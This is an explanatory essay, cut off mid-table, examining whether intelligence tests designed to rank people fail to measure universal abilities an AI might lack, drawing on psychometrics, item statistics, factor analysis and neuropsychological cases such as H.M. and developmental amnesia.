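# Whether tests built to rank people mislead us about what AI lacks

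## The claim and the terms it uses

An intelligence test is a set of questions and puzzles that psychologists use to compare people's mental abilities. The people who take one already share many abilities, such as seeing objects, remembering yesterday, following speech and expecting a dropped cup to fall. AI developers compare their models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score, and commentators often compare these scores with people's intelligence test scores. Some sceptics think this comparison is misleading because a test designed to show how people differ may not measure the abilities they all share. An AI could then score well while lacking one of those abilities.

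Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, stated the core of this argument in a comment under Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). "Differences between people are less directly revelative of what's important in human intelligence," Benson-Tilsen wrote, and guessed that nearly all children have nearly all of what intelligence consists of. In Benson-Tilsen's view, adults fail to appreciate how much a child does in "constructing zer world" ("zer" is a gender-neutral pronoun).

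The remark answered another commenter, who had approached creativity by considering "really smart people". The commenter suggested that such people handle more complexity at a time, have a better stock of concepts to combine, and search that stock more efficiently. The commenter thought that current AI models had basically all the tools of a moderately smart person for producing new ideas. The main things they lacked were the habit of noticing when they were doing a poor imitation of a task and the persistence to carry out long plans. Benson-Tilsen objects to starting with really smart people, because comparing a brilliant person with an ordinary one picks out only what the brilliant person has in addition. It leaves out everything the two have in common, which is most of creativity if Benson-Tilsen's guess about children is right.

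A footrace works the same way. The finishing order depends on training, build and muscle, and hardly at all on having legs, since every runner has them. Someone who studied only the finishing times would never learn that legs matter. A car could beat every runner and still be unable to climb stairs, because it has no legs.

Benson-Tilsen's own example of a shared ability is world construction, in which a young child forms concepts of objects, people, places and causes from experience. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a July 2025 dialogue with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen illustrates it with the concept of a chair. Children form this concept largely on their own and afterwards attach the word "chair" to it. Benson-Tilsen denied that the language and image models of the time learned this way, and thought that people who ask whether AGI is near are really asking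 about this ability.

### The argument, premise by premise

The comment is about people and does not mention tests. Turning it into an argument about test scores takes several more steps:

1. Intelligence tests record differences between people.
2. Universal abilities, meaning those that nearly every healthy human develops, hardly differ from one person to the next.
3. So a person's score leaves the universal abilities unmeasured.
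4. Those who read the score assume these abilities anyway, because the taker is human.
5. When the taker is an AI, nothing supports that assumption.

If all five hold, a high score gives no assurance that an AI has the universal abilities.

The argument does not depend on the tests being bad at ranking people. Lubinski (2025), a psychologist who defends ability testing, describes the measurement of human abilities as unmatched in the behavioural sciences for practical effectiveness, and as maligned for that success. Someone who accepts the argument can agree, because a test may rank people usefully and still be the wrong place to look for what they share. On the critical side, Zipory argues in *Intelligence* that psychologists' whole concept of intelligence developed in a context of inequality, and that even the sociologists who attack the tests have trouble escaping it. That claim goes further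 than premise 1, which concerns only what the tests record.

Most universal abilities come in degrees, so premise 2 is plausible about whether someone has an ability but often false about how much of it they have. People differ a good deal in how many digits they can repeat back, which intelligence tests measure, but much less in whether they can form memories at all.

Most of the difficulty is in premise 3, because "unmeasured" can mean two things. It can mean that an ability contributes nothing to the differences between people's scores, or that someone without the ability could score just as well. For example, being able to see explains none of the variation in sighted people's scores on a printed puzzle, yet someone who could not see the page would fail. Premises 1 and 2 support only the first claim. The conclusion about AI needs the second, stronger claim, which requires evidence about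 particular tests and abilities.

Premises 4 and 5 concern the person reading the score. That person can reasonably assume that a human test-taker can recognise a face or remember breakfast, so examiners don't need to check. The same assumption about an AI would need a different justification. Benson-Tilsen's post makes a related point about a "broken inference" from what a speaker says to what the speaker understands, and this is one reason for the post's relatively late forecast of AGI.

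The argument also rests on an unstated premise that a missing universal ability is worth worrying about. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt this: people have made themselves the standard, so AI looks uneven and they do not. By some other standard, the human profile would look uneven too. So anyone who uses the argument to belittle an AI system has to explain what the missing ability is for and why the system could not get the same results another way.

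The premises depend on different kinds of evidence. Evidence about the first comes from how test makers choose their questions, about the second from studies of infants, and about the third from the scores of people who lack some common ability. The last two depend on how AI systems reach their answers and on how the same systems perform when someone tests the universal abilities directly.

### What an IQ score means

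Alfred Binet, a French psychologist, built the first practical intelligence test to identify children who needed special teaching. France had made schooling compulsory, and in 1904 the government set up a commission on children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published the test the next year. A revision in 1908 sorted the tasks by the age at which most children could do them, which gave each child a "mental age". From the beginning, the test was meant to show how far a child was behind or ahead of others of the same age.

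Later psychologists turned mental age into a quotient, dividing it by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. The formula makes little sense for adults, since a typical sixty-year-old does not outperform a typical thirty-year-old by a factor of two, and modern tests use a different one:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

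Here x is the taker's raw score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores in a norm group. The norm group is a large sample of people of about the taker's age who took the test when its publisher set the scale. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean, so an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the norm group's mean. Publishers fit the scores to a normal distribution, or bell curve, on which about one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, and one in 740 above 145.

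An IQ score is a person's position in a group, and it changes when the group changes. *How Intelligence Can Be a Solution to Consequential World Problems* recounts that IQs rose around the world during the 20th century by roughly 30 points on average, or two standard deviations. Someone whose answers earned 100 against the norms at the end of the century would have earned about 130 against those at its start. The score also comes without an independent account of what it measures. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that measurable intelligence must at first be defined as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. Boring thought this definition was narrow but the only rigorous place to start.

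Adding items that everyone passes doesn't change anyone's IQ under this formula. Suppose a test has 40 items (an item is one question or task), and the norm group averages 24 correct with a standard deviation of 6. A person who gets 30 right has an IQ of 115. Now add ten items that every person passes, such as saying where a ball has gone after it rolls behind a screen. Everyone's raw score rises by ten, so the mean also rises by ten, the standard deviation stays at 6, and the person with an IQ of 115 still has 115. The new items don't help rank people, and a publisher would save time by cutting them.

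Suppose an imaginary AI takes both versions, getting the same 30 items right and failing all ten of the easy ones. Its IQ is 115 on the short test. On the long test, its 30 correct answers out of 50 are four below the new mean, which gives it an IQ of 90. The 25-point difference comes entirely from the ten easy items, which are useless for telling people apart.

### Two ways to read a score

IQ is a norm-referenced score, which means it ranks a test taker against others. A criterion-referenced score shows whether the taker can do a certain task, regardless of who else can. The American psychologist Robert Glaser drew this contrast in 1963. A driving test is the usual example of a criterion-referenced test. Examiners pass every candidate who can park, signal and stop safely, and the test still works if everyone passes.

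The two aims lead to different choices of test items. Someone building a norm-referenced test has little use for an item that everybody gets right, but someone building a criterion-referenced test may keep it because the skill still matters. Being able to brake, for example, is just as important when every driver can do it.

ARC-AGI-1, a well-known AI test, has been described as a check for a minimum level of ability, much like a driving test. In each puzzle, the taker works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the test's creator, François Chollet, called it the most basic possible assessment of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He said that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt to the unfamiliar, while passing it meant that a system had some fluid intelligence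 but showed rather little about how much, or about how close the system was to a person. Most people who cite benchmark results want to know those last two things.

Benchmarks in general have features of both kinds of test. The raw result is usually the share of tasks a model completed, which resembles a criterion-referenced score. But developers and journalists mostly use it to say which model is ahead, or whether a model has passed the human average, and both are comparisons with other test-takers.

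### IQ as a yardstick for AI

People do make the comparison that the argument warns against. *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said AI gains very roughly one standard deviation of IQ every year. He presented this as a feeling, not a scientific claim. Taken literally, it means 15 points a year. A system that matched the average person would, three years later, outscore all but one person in 740. A little over three years after that, it would pass an IQ of about 195, a level the bell curve predicts roughly one person alive would reach. Beyond that point, the number loses its meaning because there is nobody left to compare the system with.

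*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* turns the same idea into a procedure. It estimates how rare a person would have to be to match the machine, then converts that rarity to an IQ using the bell curve, without settling what intelligence is. Mathematics suits this best because its competitions are arranged in levels and have published results. The essay uses an American birth cohort of about 4.1 million as the denominator. It calls the result a "Math-IQ equivalent", and the qualifier is important because, by this method, a pocket calculator has a higher arithmetic IQ than any living person. A human prodigy with a rare score also has ordinary abilities, such as getting to the competition, but the procedure gives no reason to expect such abilities in a machine.

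Talk of a single scale has also reached policy. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits and steps require some way to tell how much smarter one system is than another, though it need not be an IQ score.

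Others reject the scale. Brock argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence, whatever it is, comes in amounts. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns unfamiliar from people. The argument from universal abilities is narrower than either position. It is compatible with IQ being a good scale for people, and it predicts problems only when the test taker may lack something that everyone in the norm group has.

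### Three versions of the charge

"The tests miss what AI lacks" can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

The strongest version of the claim is that the tests cannot detect a missing ability because no item depends on it, so a taker without it would get the same score. For a given ability, one clear case in which takers who lack it score lower as a result can refute this. If the claim is true, detecting the missing ability requires a different test, because a closer reading of the results won't reveal it.

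A more moderate version says that tests could detect the gap but usually do not. Suitable items exist or would be easy to write, but test makers leave them out because, like the ten easy items above, they do not help to rank people. On this version, the problem is how test makers choose items, and including the missing ones would fix it.

The third version of the claim is that readers misinterpret the results. What an AI lacks does show up, as a failed item or a low score on one part, but people look only at the total, or assume it implies the same things about an AI as it would about a person. In that case the existing tests may be good enough, provided that those who publish the results report each part separately and that readers stop assuming an AI has the other abilities a person with the same score would have.

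Different versions of the claim may fit different abilities. A printed puzzle clearly requires sight, but it is much less clear whether it also requires lasting memory or the concepts a toddler forms.

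## How intelligence tests drop abilities that everyone has

The publisher of an intelligence test drafts more items than the test needs and discards many of them. Western Michigan University's *Credentialing checklist* sets out the profession's joint standards, which put a statement of the test's purpose before any item writing. When the purpose is to rank people, the publisher tries the items on a sample, discards those that nearly everyone passes or fails, and keeps those that correlate with the total score. It then gives the remaining items to a norm group to set the scale.

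Abilities that everyone shares can drop out of a test before anyone calculates statistics on the questions. According to EBSCO's *Norm-Referenced Testing*, publishers of school tests go through textbooks and workbooks and write questions on the skills that come up most often. No textbook teaches that a toy still exists after someone covers it with a cloth, because no pupil needs the lesson, so a writer who works this way would never write a question about it. Writers of intelligence tests draw on a wider range of skills, but they too want tasks that some people do better than others.

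Test makers then use the tryout to remove easy items on purpose. Patten explains in *Norm criterion referenced tests* that makers of ranking tests favour items that about half the tryout sample answers correctly. At the next step, they may drop even an item that half the sample passes, if those who pass it do no better on the rest of the test than those who fail it.

Test publishers choose which people to set the norms on, as well as which items to include. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is the intelligence test that psychologists give most often to adults, and Canivez (2010), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, reviews how its publisher set the norms. The norm group had 2,200 people in 13 age groups and closely matched the US census on sex, ethnicity, education and region. But the publisher left out people with uncorrected sensory impairments, limited communication,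 or restricted arm or hand movement, and people whose illness or medication might affect their performance. This is sensible, because problems such as uncorrected poor eyesight could lower the norms, but it also removes many of the people who lack an ability that nearly everyone else has.

### What an easy item is worth

If a pass is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of an item's scores, which measures how much people differ on it, is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of takers who pass. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the takers pass. When 998 people out of 1,000 pass, it is 0.998 × 0.002, or about 0.002.

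Such a small variance limits how strongly the item can correlate with anything else. We can split the same 1,000 people into a top half and a bottom half by total score. The correlation between passing the item and being in the top half is highest if both people who fail are in the bottom half. Even then, all 500 people in the top half and 498 of the 500 in the bottom half pass, so the correlation is only about 0.045. When the proportion p who pass an item is at least half, this correlation can be at most √((1 − p)/p), which falls quickly as items get easier.

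| Share of takers who pass | Variance of the item | Highest possible correlation with a half-and-half split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.23 |
| 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 0 | undefined |

Splitting people into a top and bottom half is a crude way to measure their total scores. If the full range of scores is used instead and follows a bell curve, the 99.8% item's correlation could reach about 0.14, provided the two people who failed it were also the two lowest scorers. A common rule of thumb is to drop items that correlate below about 0.2, so this one would probably still be dropped. The item can be useful despite its low correlation, because in the best case it picks out exactly the two weakest people in a thousand, and the correlation is low only because there are so few of them.

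Item response theory leads to the same choice by another route. This is a family of models that give the chance of passing an item from the taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In the simplest one, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of passing is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both in units called logits. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and someone four logits above it passes 98.2% of the time. An item's information, meaning how much an answer helps to estimate the taker's ability, is P(1 − P), which is the variance formula applied to one person's chance of passing. It peaks at 0.25 when ability equals difficulty, and is about 0.018 for the taker four logits above the item. A tester would need about 14 items that easy to learn as much about this person as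 from one item whose difficulty matches their ability.

Computer-adaptive tests take this further. The software chooses each item based on the answers so far, usually picking the one that gives the most information about the taker's ability, so an able taker hardly ever sees an easy item. People then take tests of very different difficulty. *Comparison of CTT and IRT* (Hambleton, 2025) explains that comparing them fairly requires ability scores that don't depend on which items they saw. Frederic Lord and other theorists were looking for such scores by the early 1950s, and some also wanted item statistics that didn't depend on the sample of people. A model that fits well can come close to both goals, except when nobody in the sample fails an item. The data then put no lower limit on the item's difficulty, which could be ten or a hundred logits below the average taker's ability.

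The same item would give the full 0.25 for a taker whose ability was near its difficulty. Its value is low because the people who usually take the test have abilities far from that level.

### Where factor analysis puts a shared ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the Wechsler test, Canivez notes, all the correlations between subtests are positive. Factor analysis is a method that explains such correlations by a few underlying variables. With one factor, a person's score on a test is

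x = mean + loading × factor + error

The mean is the average score on that test, the factor is how far the person is above or below average on the underlying variable, and the loading is how strongly the test depends on that variable. When a whole set of mental tests depends on one factor, psychologists call that factor g, for general factor. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the psychometricians Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden describe this model as a linear regression on a variable that nobody observes directly. The Rasch model is its logistic counterpart.

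Suppose three tests with standardised scores have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The model predicts that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The tests' mean scores don't affect these correlations, because a correlation uses only people's deviations from the mean.

Suppose that being able to see adds 20 points to everyone's score on each test. Every mean rises by 20, but nobody's deviation from the mean changes, so the correlations, and the g calculated from them, stay the same.

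Solving a printed puzzle requires sight, but a factor analysis of sighted people can't distinguish that requirement from a 20-point bonus given to everyone. When everyone tested has an ability, the correlations between their scores are the same whether or not the correct answers depend on it.

Sight would affect the correlation between tests noticeably if enough people in the sample lacked it. Suppose the two tests that correlate at 0.56 each have a standard deviation of 10 among sighted people. If a random half of the sample were blind and so scored 20 points lower on each test, the correlation would rise to 0.78, and an analyst would find a large common factor that was mostly sight. If only one person in a thousand were blind, the correlation would be 0.562, and nobody would notice the difference.

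### Hands, legs and heritability

Heritability has the same problem. It is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people. Genes direct the growth of hands, and nearly everyone is born with two. Most people with fewer lost one through injury or illness, so the heritability of having two hands is close to zero.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that studies of genetic differences "bypass entirely the question of what all humans have in common". They write that having two legs has zero heritability, yet nobody would deny that the genome specifies the number. They say the same of the capacity for language.

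Tooby, an anthropologist, and Cosmides, a psychologist, also explain why people should share complicated mental mechanisms. Such a mechanism needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mechanism needed 20 genes and each person had an even, independent chance of carrying each one, only about one person in a million would have the full set. Natural selection could hardly build or maintain a mechanism that way, so the necessary genes have to become nearly universal. The remaining genetic differences are mostly differences of degree. Stomachs, for example, vary in size and acidity but have the same basic design. Heritable traits are therefore an unrepresentative sample of human traits. Tooby and Cosmides add that shared abilities such as seeing objects feel effortless, but that AI researchers who tried to program them found that even moving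 a few blocks around is complicated.

Not everyone accepts this account of the mind, but the argument about tests doesn't depend on it. If all children learn that objects are solid because they all grow up among solid objects, that knowledge will vary as little as an innate ability would.

The parallel with heritability doesn't hold for raw test scores. Heritability is a ratio of variances, so it can't capture a trait that doesn't vary, such as having two legs in a population where everyone does. A raw score counts correct answers, so it can fall when a test taker lacks an ability, even if that ability never explained differences between earlier test takers.

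### Psychology's two disciplines

Psychologists have long known that studying what people share is separate from studying how they differ. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Cronbach (1957) called these experimental and correlational psychology. Experimenters change the conditions and compare average results, treating differences between people as error. Correlational psychologists keep the conditions fixed and study those differences. Intelligence testing belongs to correlational psychology, which, Cronbach said, "studies only variance among organisms".

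In an example from Cronbach, engineers enlarge a workplace's displays until the most short-sighted worker can read them as well as anyone. Workers still need eyesight to do the job, but an eye test no longer predicts who will do it well, so the employer has no reason to use one in choosing staff.

Cronbach wanted the two disciplines to merge and study how people and conditions interact. His division also makes the complaint about intelligence tests less serious, because psychologists have studied shared abilities at length, mostly outside intelligence testing, by hiding objects, dimming lights or delaying recall and seeing how performance changes.

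Half a century later, the two disciplines had still not merged, according to *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (2009), a chapter by Borsboom and three co-authors that reuses Cronbach's title. It compares the disciplines to two teams of extraterrestrials studying cars. One team examines a few cars closely and finds a fuel system, a cooling system and a transmission. The other surveys the whole population of cars and sums up the differences as sportiness, reliability and luxury. Both descriptions are accurate, but sportiness is not a part of a car, and the survey alone does not show how a car works.

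Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, accepted something like this. In passages Borsboom quotes, Jensen wrote that g is not a mental process such as perception, learning or memory, and that it "could never have been discovered with N = 1", that is, by studying a single person.

Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose behaviour over time followed different factor models, with one factor for some people and up to four for others. A single factor was still enough to fit the differences between these people. In a later simulation, Molenaar compared each person's scores on the between-person factor with scores from that person's own data over time. The correlations were low, and some were negative. We can therefore learn very little about the processes inside any one person from finding a clear g in a population.

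Borsboom and colleagues consider the seemingly obvious claim that Einstein would have failed an IQ test if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly. They argue that it only compares human beings with fruit flies and doesn't describe what intelligence did inside Einstein. Height is different, because platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown that intelligence works the same way.

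The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if an underlying variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are. Whoever is right about causes, a factor analysis does not list what a mind needs to take the test.

### Easy items in real tests

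Real tests are less extreme than the procedure for building them suggests. For the fourth edition of the Wechsler test, the publisher added easier items as well as harder ones, and the scale runs from 40 to 160. Low scorers are among the people psychologists most need to assess. Pearson's *Test Framework and Revisions* explains that the company kept the task of repeating digits in their original order partly to give people with intellectual disabilities enough "floor items", which are easy enough for the lowest scorers.

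The first Binet scale, from 1905, began with even easier tasks, such as following a lighted match with the eyes, grasping an object, and telling a piece of chocolate from a piece of wood. Almost any adult would pass all of these, but they were useful to Binet and Simon, who wanted to identify severe disability.

Easy items in modern adult tests are mostly easier versions of the other items. Repeating two digits is a short version of repeating seven, and it does not show whether the taker will remember the examiner tomorrow. Many takers also never attempt the easiest items, because on many Wechsler subtests the examiner starts an ordinary adult partway through and gives credit for the earlier items if the first answers are right. This saves time with people, who can nearly always do the easier items. An AI tested under the same rule would get credit for items nobody had checked it could do.

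There is also little direct evidence about people at the bottom of the scale. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 31,600 scores below 40, so a representative sample of 2,200 would usually include nobody who scores that low.

### Getting the shared ability back from the means

Statisticians could object that they don't have to discard the means. Many factor models include them, and researchers use those models to compare groups.

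With only one group, including the mean in the model does not help much. If the average score is 24, a shared ability might account for 20 points or none, and the data fit both equally well. A second group without the ability can distinguish these possibilities. If its members score 20 points lower on some tests than people in the first group with the same level of the underlying factor, the model will show a gap that the factor does not explain. The statistics can therefore detect a shared ability, but only if some test takers lack it and some tasks depend on it.

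### Whether hard items need the easy abilities

The strongest objection to this argument is that hard items still require the abilities that everyone has. To solve an arithmetic problem that an examiner reads aloud, a person has to hear it, understand the language, keep the figures in mind and remember the question while working. Even if a publisher cuts every item that tests only whether the taker understands a simple sentence, a person who lacked that understanding would still get the arithmetic problem wrong.

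The Rasch model assumes a version of this reply. Under the model, someone with an even chance on an item four logits easier than the average item has a 1.8% chance on the average item. Someone with an even chance on the average item has less than a 1% chance of passing it while failing the easy one. If the model fits a test taker, success on hard items is good evidence that they could do the easy ones, so leaving out the easy items loses very little information.

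A single Rasch scale assumes that whatever makes a test taker good at hard items also makes them good at easy ones. This is often a fair assumption for people, because they solve hard problems using abilities they all have. A machine may solve them differently. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being able to see the board or pick up a piece, and a single Rasch scale can't properly represent a test taker like that. The easiest way to judge whether a high score requires a shared ability is to look at people who lack it.

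### What the mathematics hides and what the publisher leaves out

Suppose a publisher did include an item about finding a toy under a cloth, and every adult in the norm group passed it. The item's variance would be zero and its correlation with every other item undefined, so the analyst would have to leave it out of the factor analysis. A better method of analysing correlations wouldn't help, because correlations can't be calculated when scores don't vary. The same mathematical limit applies to g and to heritability, since both are based on differences between people.

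If a test kept an item that everyone gets right, it would still record a wrong answer for an AI that failed it. Publishers choose to leave such items out, and a publisher with another purpose could keep them.

Makers of criterion-referenced tests often do choose differently, and then find that the standard statistics don't suit their tests. After good teaching, a whole class may pass every item, which is the result the teacher wants, but a reliability coefficient that depends on differences between pupils would make the test look worthless. The measurement specialists Popham and Husek pointed out in 1969 that much of traditional test theory did not work well for such tests, as *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* recounts.

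Popham, in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, also argues that the terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe the conclusions people draw from scores, not the tests themselves. A psychologist can therefore set aside an AI's IQ and go through its answers, asking what each item required. That would reveal a missing ability wherever an item depended on it. The case against AI test scores depends on the claim that a taker without the ability would do well, but neither the mathematics nor the publisher's choice of items implies this.

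## What intelligence tests show in people and animals that lack a common human ability

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from H.M., a 27-year-old with epilepsy that drugs could not control. The seizures became milder, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events. Nearly every healthy person can form such memories, so H.M.'s test results are direct evidence on whether losing such a common ability lowers an intelligence score.

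H.M.'s IQ score did not fall after his operation. A psychologist had measured it at 104 the month before, and Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that twenty months afterwards it was 112, with a striking gain in arithmetic. They thought he might have been less drowsy. But he scored 67 on the Wechsler Memory Scale, which gives a "memory quotient" with an average of about 100. He got none of the harder pairs right on the part that tests whether people can learn pairs of words, and practice did not help.

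The loss was obvious at home. Ten months after his family moved a few blocks along the same street, H.M. still had not learned the new address. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was even if he had used it the day before. He read the same magazines again and again without finding them familiar, and half an hour after lunch with Milner he could not remember having eaten. He could still learn some things, though. In later experiments Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had done it before.

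IQ scores did not reveal the difference in memory between two of Scoville's other patients. D.C., a doctor, had an IQ of 122 after surgery and a memory quotient of 70. He told Milner he had arrived at the hospital the night before, although he had been there for six weeks. I.S., from whom Scoville removed less tissue, also had an IQ of 122, but a memory quotient of 125. The evidence is less clear for M.B., the third patient with severe memory loss, whose IQ was 78. Most of the psychiatric patients had been too disturbed for detailed testing before surgery, so nobody can say whether the operation lowered that score.

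### Why the score held up

H.M. and the other severe cases could keep a three-digit number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted them, but they lost it as soon as their attention moved to something else. This is disastrous in daily life but barely affects an intelligence test score, because each item takes only seconds or minutes and doesn't depend on earlier ones. H.M. would probably have failed the last question if it had depended on the first. He also didn't need new memories to define words or answer general knowledge questions, because he had learned the answers before his operation.

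The strongest version of the charge is right for this ability and this test, because people can lose the ability and keep their score. But Milner found the loss with another standard test, which David Wechsler had published in 1945. Clinical psychologists give people with suspected brain damage a battery of tests, covering memory, language, perception and planning, because an IQ score can miss so much. People can defend IQ tests without claiming that they are enough to assess brain damage.

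Even the total score on a memory test can hide a memory problem. One man's hippocampi shrank by half after meningitis. The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, and Scoville had removed much of it from H.M. The man had a verbal IQ of 136 and a general memory score of 88, which is low but unremarkable. His score for recall after a delay, however, was 50, the lowest on the scale.

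### People who never had the memory

H.M. had 27 years of memories to draw on when he took the test, which makes him a poor model of a mind that never had the ability. People whose hippocampus was damaged in infancy or childhood are better models. *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1997) describes three such people, Beth, Jon and Kate. One was injured at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine, though later papers also date Jon's injury to around birth.

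All three had severe trouble remembering everyday events. In one experiment they saw 20 objects, each paired with a place on a screen, and then had to choose which of two objects belonged in each place. Healthy people learned the pairs in fewer than two rounds on average, but none of the three learned them in ten. Jon made 75 errors in 200 choices, Beth made 86 and Kate made 95, while guessing would have produced about 100. Yet they went to mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were average or a little below.

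Researchers call this condition developmental amnesia, and they have since found the same pattern in larger groups. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, review 18 patients with a mean IQ of 95 and a mean memory quotient of 61, against 108 for a comparison group. They also describe Jon, who often took the Underground to their laboratory. One day the station lift was broken and he had to climb 171 steps, but when he arrived he said he had taken the lift. When they asked how he knew, he said he always did.

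The memory impairment seems to depend on the delay before recall. In *Developmental amnesia and its relationship to degree of hippocampal atrophy*, Isaacs, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues compared adolescents with developmental amnesia to others born preterm. The hippocampi were about 40% smaller than normal in the first group and 8–9% smaller in the second. The groups had equivalent IQs and did equally well at immediate recall, but differed markedly at delayed recall.

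Selection may explain why people with developmental amnesia have poor memory but relatively normal intelligence. Doctors diagnose the condition when memory is much worse than intelligence, so a child whose IQ had also dropped would probably get a different diagnosis. *Hippocampal damage and memory impairment in congenital cyanotic heart disease* (2017) largely avoids this problem because the researchers chose 41 children by their medical history. All had been short of oxygen as newborns, before surgeons corrected a heart defect. As a group, they had smaller hippocampi and worse memory for events than healthy children, but relatively normal intelligence, which suggests that selection did not create the pattern.

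Vargha-Khadem thinks these children can learn enough to do well on an IQ test because the hippocampus is necessary for episodic memory (memory of particular events), but neighbouring tissue can support semantic memory (knowledge of facts). Tulving and Markowitsch (1998), in *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, favour this view and set out a rival one from Larry Squire and Stuart Zola, who thought the patients might have enough episodic memory left to pick up facts slowly. *Slowly Learned But Not Forgotten*, a more recent study of someone who developed amnesia in childhood, reports that this person did learn new facts slowly, and retained them.

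Whichever explanation is right, these people can still learn lasting facts. Some adults with similar damage do worse at this. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe P.S., who was injured at 40 and kept a good vocabulary, but had trouble with words that had entered the language since. An intelligence test that used only recent words might have caught the problem. Someone who had never been able to retain anything would have no vocabulary at all and would surely score very low.

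This limits what the cases can show about world construction. Jon learned what lifts, stations and laboratories are. A child who had never formed concepts of objects or people could hardly follow the examiner's instructions, so in humans, lacking these concepts would lower the score. These patients do show that a person can sometimes get an ordinary score in an unusual way, which gives some reason to expect the same of a machine.

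### A superior score and a failed working life

Memory loss shows up on memory tests, but the problems of the patient E.V.R. were harder to explain. His behaviour changed profoundly after surgeons removed tissue from the underside and lower inner surface of both frontal lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described the case in 1985, found that he still could not meet his personal and professional responsibilities eight years after the surgery. He could take hours to decide where to eat.

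His measured intelligence was superior, so people concluded that he was malingering. They assumed that someone with a high score must also have the everyday abilities that usually come with it, which is premise 4 of the argument applied to a human being.

The standard neuropsychological examination found nothing else wrong with E.V.R., although brain scans showed the damage. This weakens the usual reply that a full battery would have found the problem. Damasio and several colleagues later devised a card game that did better. Players choose cards from four decks, two of which pay more at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players learn to avoid those two, while patients with damage like E.V.R.'s tend to keep choosing them. A task could therefore detect the loss, but only after someone suspected it and designed the task.

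E.V.R. is a less clear case than H.M. because healthy people vary a great deal in how sensibly they run their lives. The universal ability here is at most the basic competence needed to keep a life going. E.V.R. had also had a normal upbringing before his surgery. Two adults whose injuries to the same brain region occurred before they were 16 months old could not behave responsibly either. They also reasoned badly about social and moral problems, which people injured as adults can often still solve in conversation. Early injury had therefore impaired more abilities, but these two adults still showed normal basic cognitive abilities on ordinary tests of thinking.

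### Losses that do lower the score

Many other losses lower IQ scores. A stroke that damages language can leave someone unable to define a word, repeat a string of digits or understand the question. People with spatial neglect, another common result of a stroke, ignore one side of what they see, so they overlook answers printed on that side of the page. Beth, in the 1997 study, had impaired intellectual development as well as amnesia. Unlike the other two patients, she had visible damage to the brain's white matter on her scans, and Vargha-Khadem and colleagues thought this damage could well explain the impairment.

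These cases differ from H.M.'s mostly in when the missing ability is needed. People use language, sight, attention and short-term memory between hearing a question and answering it, so losing any of them lowers their score. They don't need to be able to remember last week or hold down a job to answer the question. An IQ score is therefore fairly good evidence that someone has the first group of abilities, but poor evidence that they have the second. An AI that kept nothing from one conversation to the next could score well for the same reason D.C. did.

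That rule is only rough, because it depends on how the test-taker solves the problem. A person needs sight to solve a printed puzzle, but a program can do without it if it receives the puzzle as a list of numbers.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tasks

Apes offer a different kind of evidence, since a healthy chimpanzee has not lost an ability. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on 16 tasks. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. Six were social, such as learning from a demonstration or following someone's gaze. The tasks took each participant three to five hours over several days.

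| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after a hidden move | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
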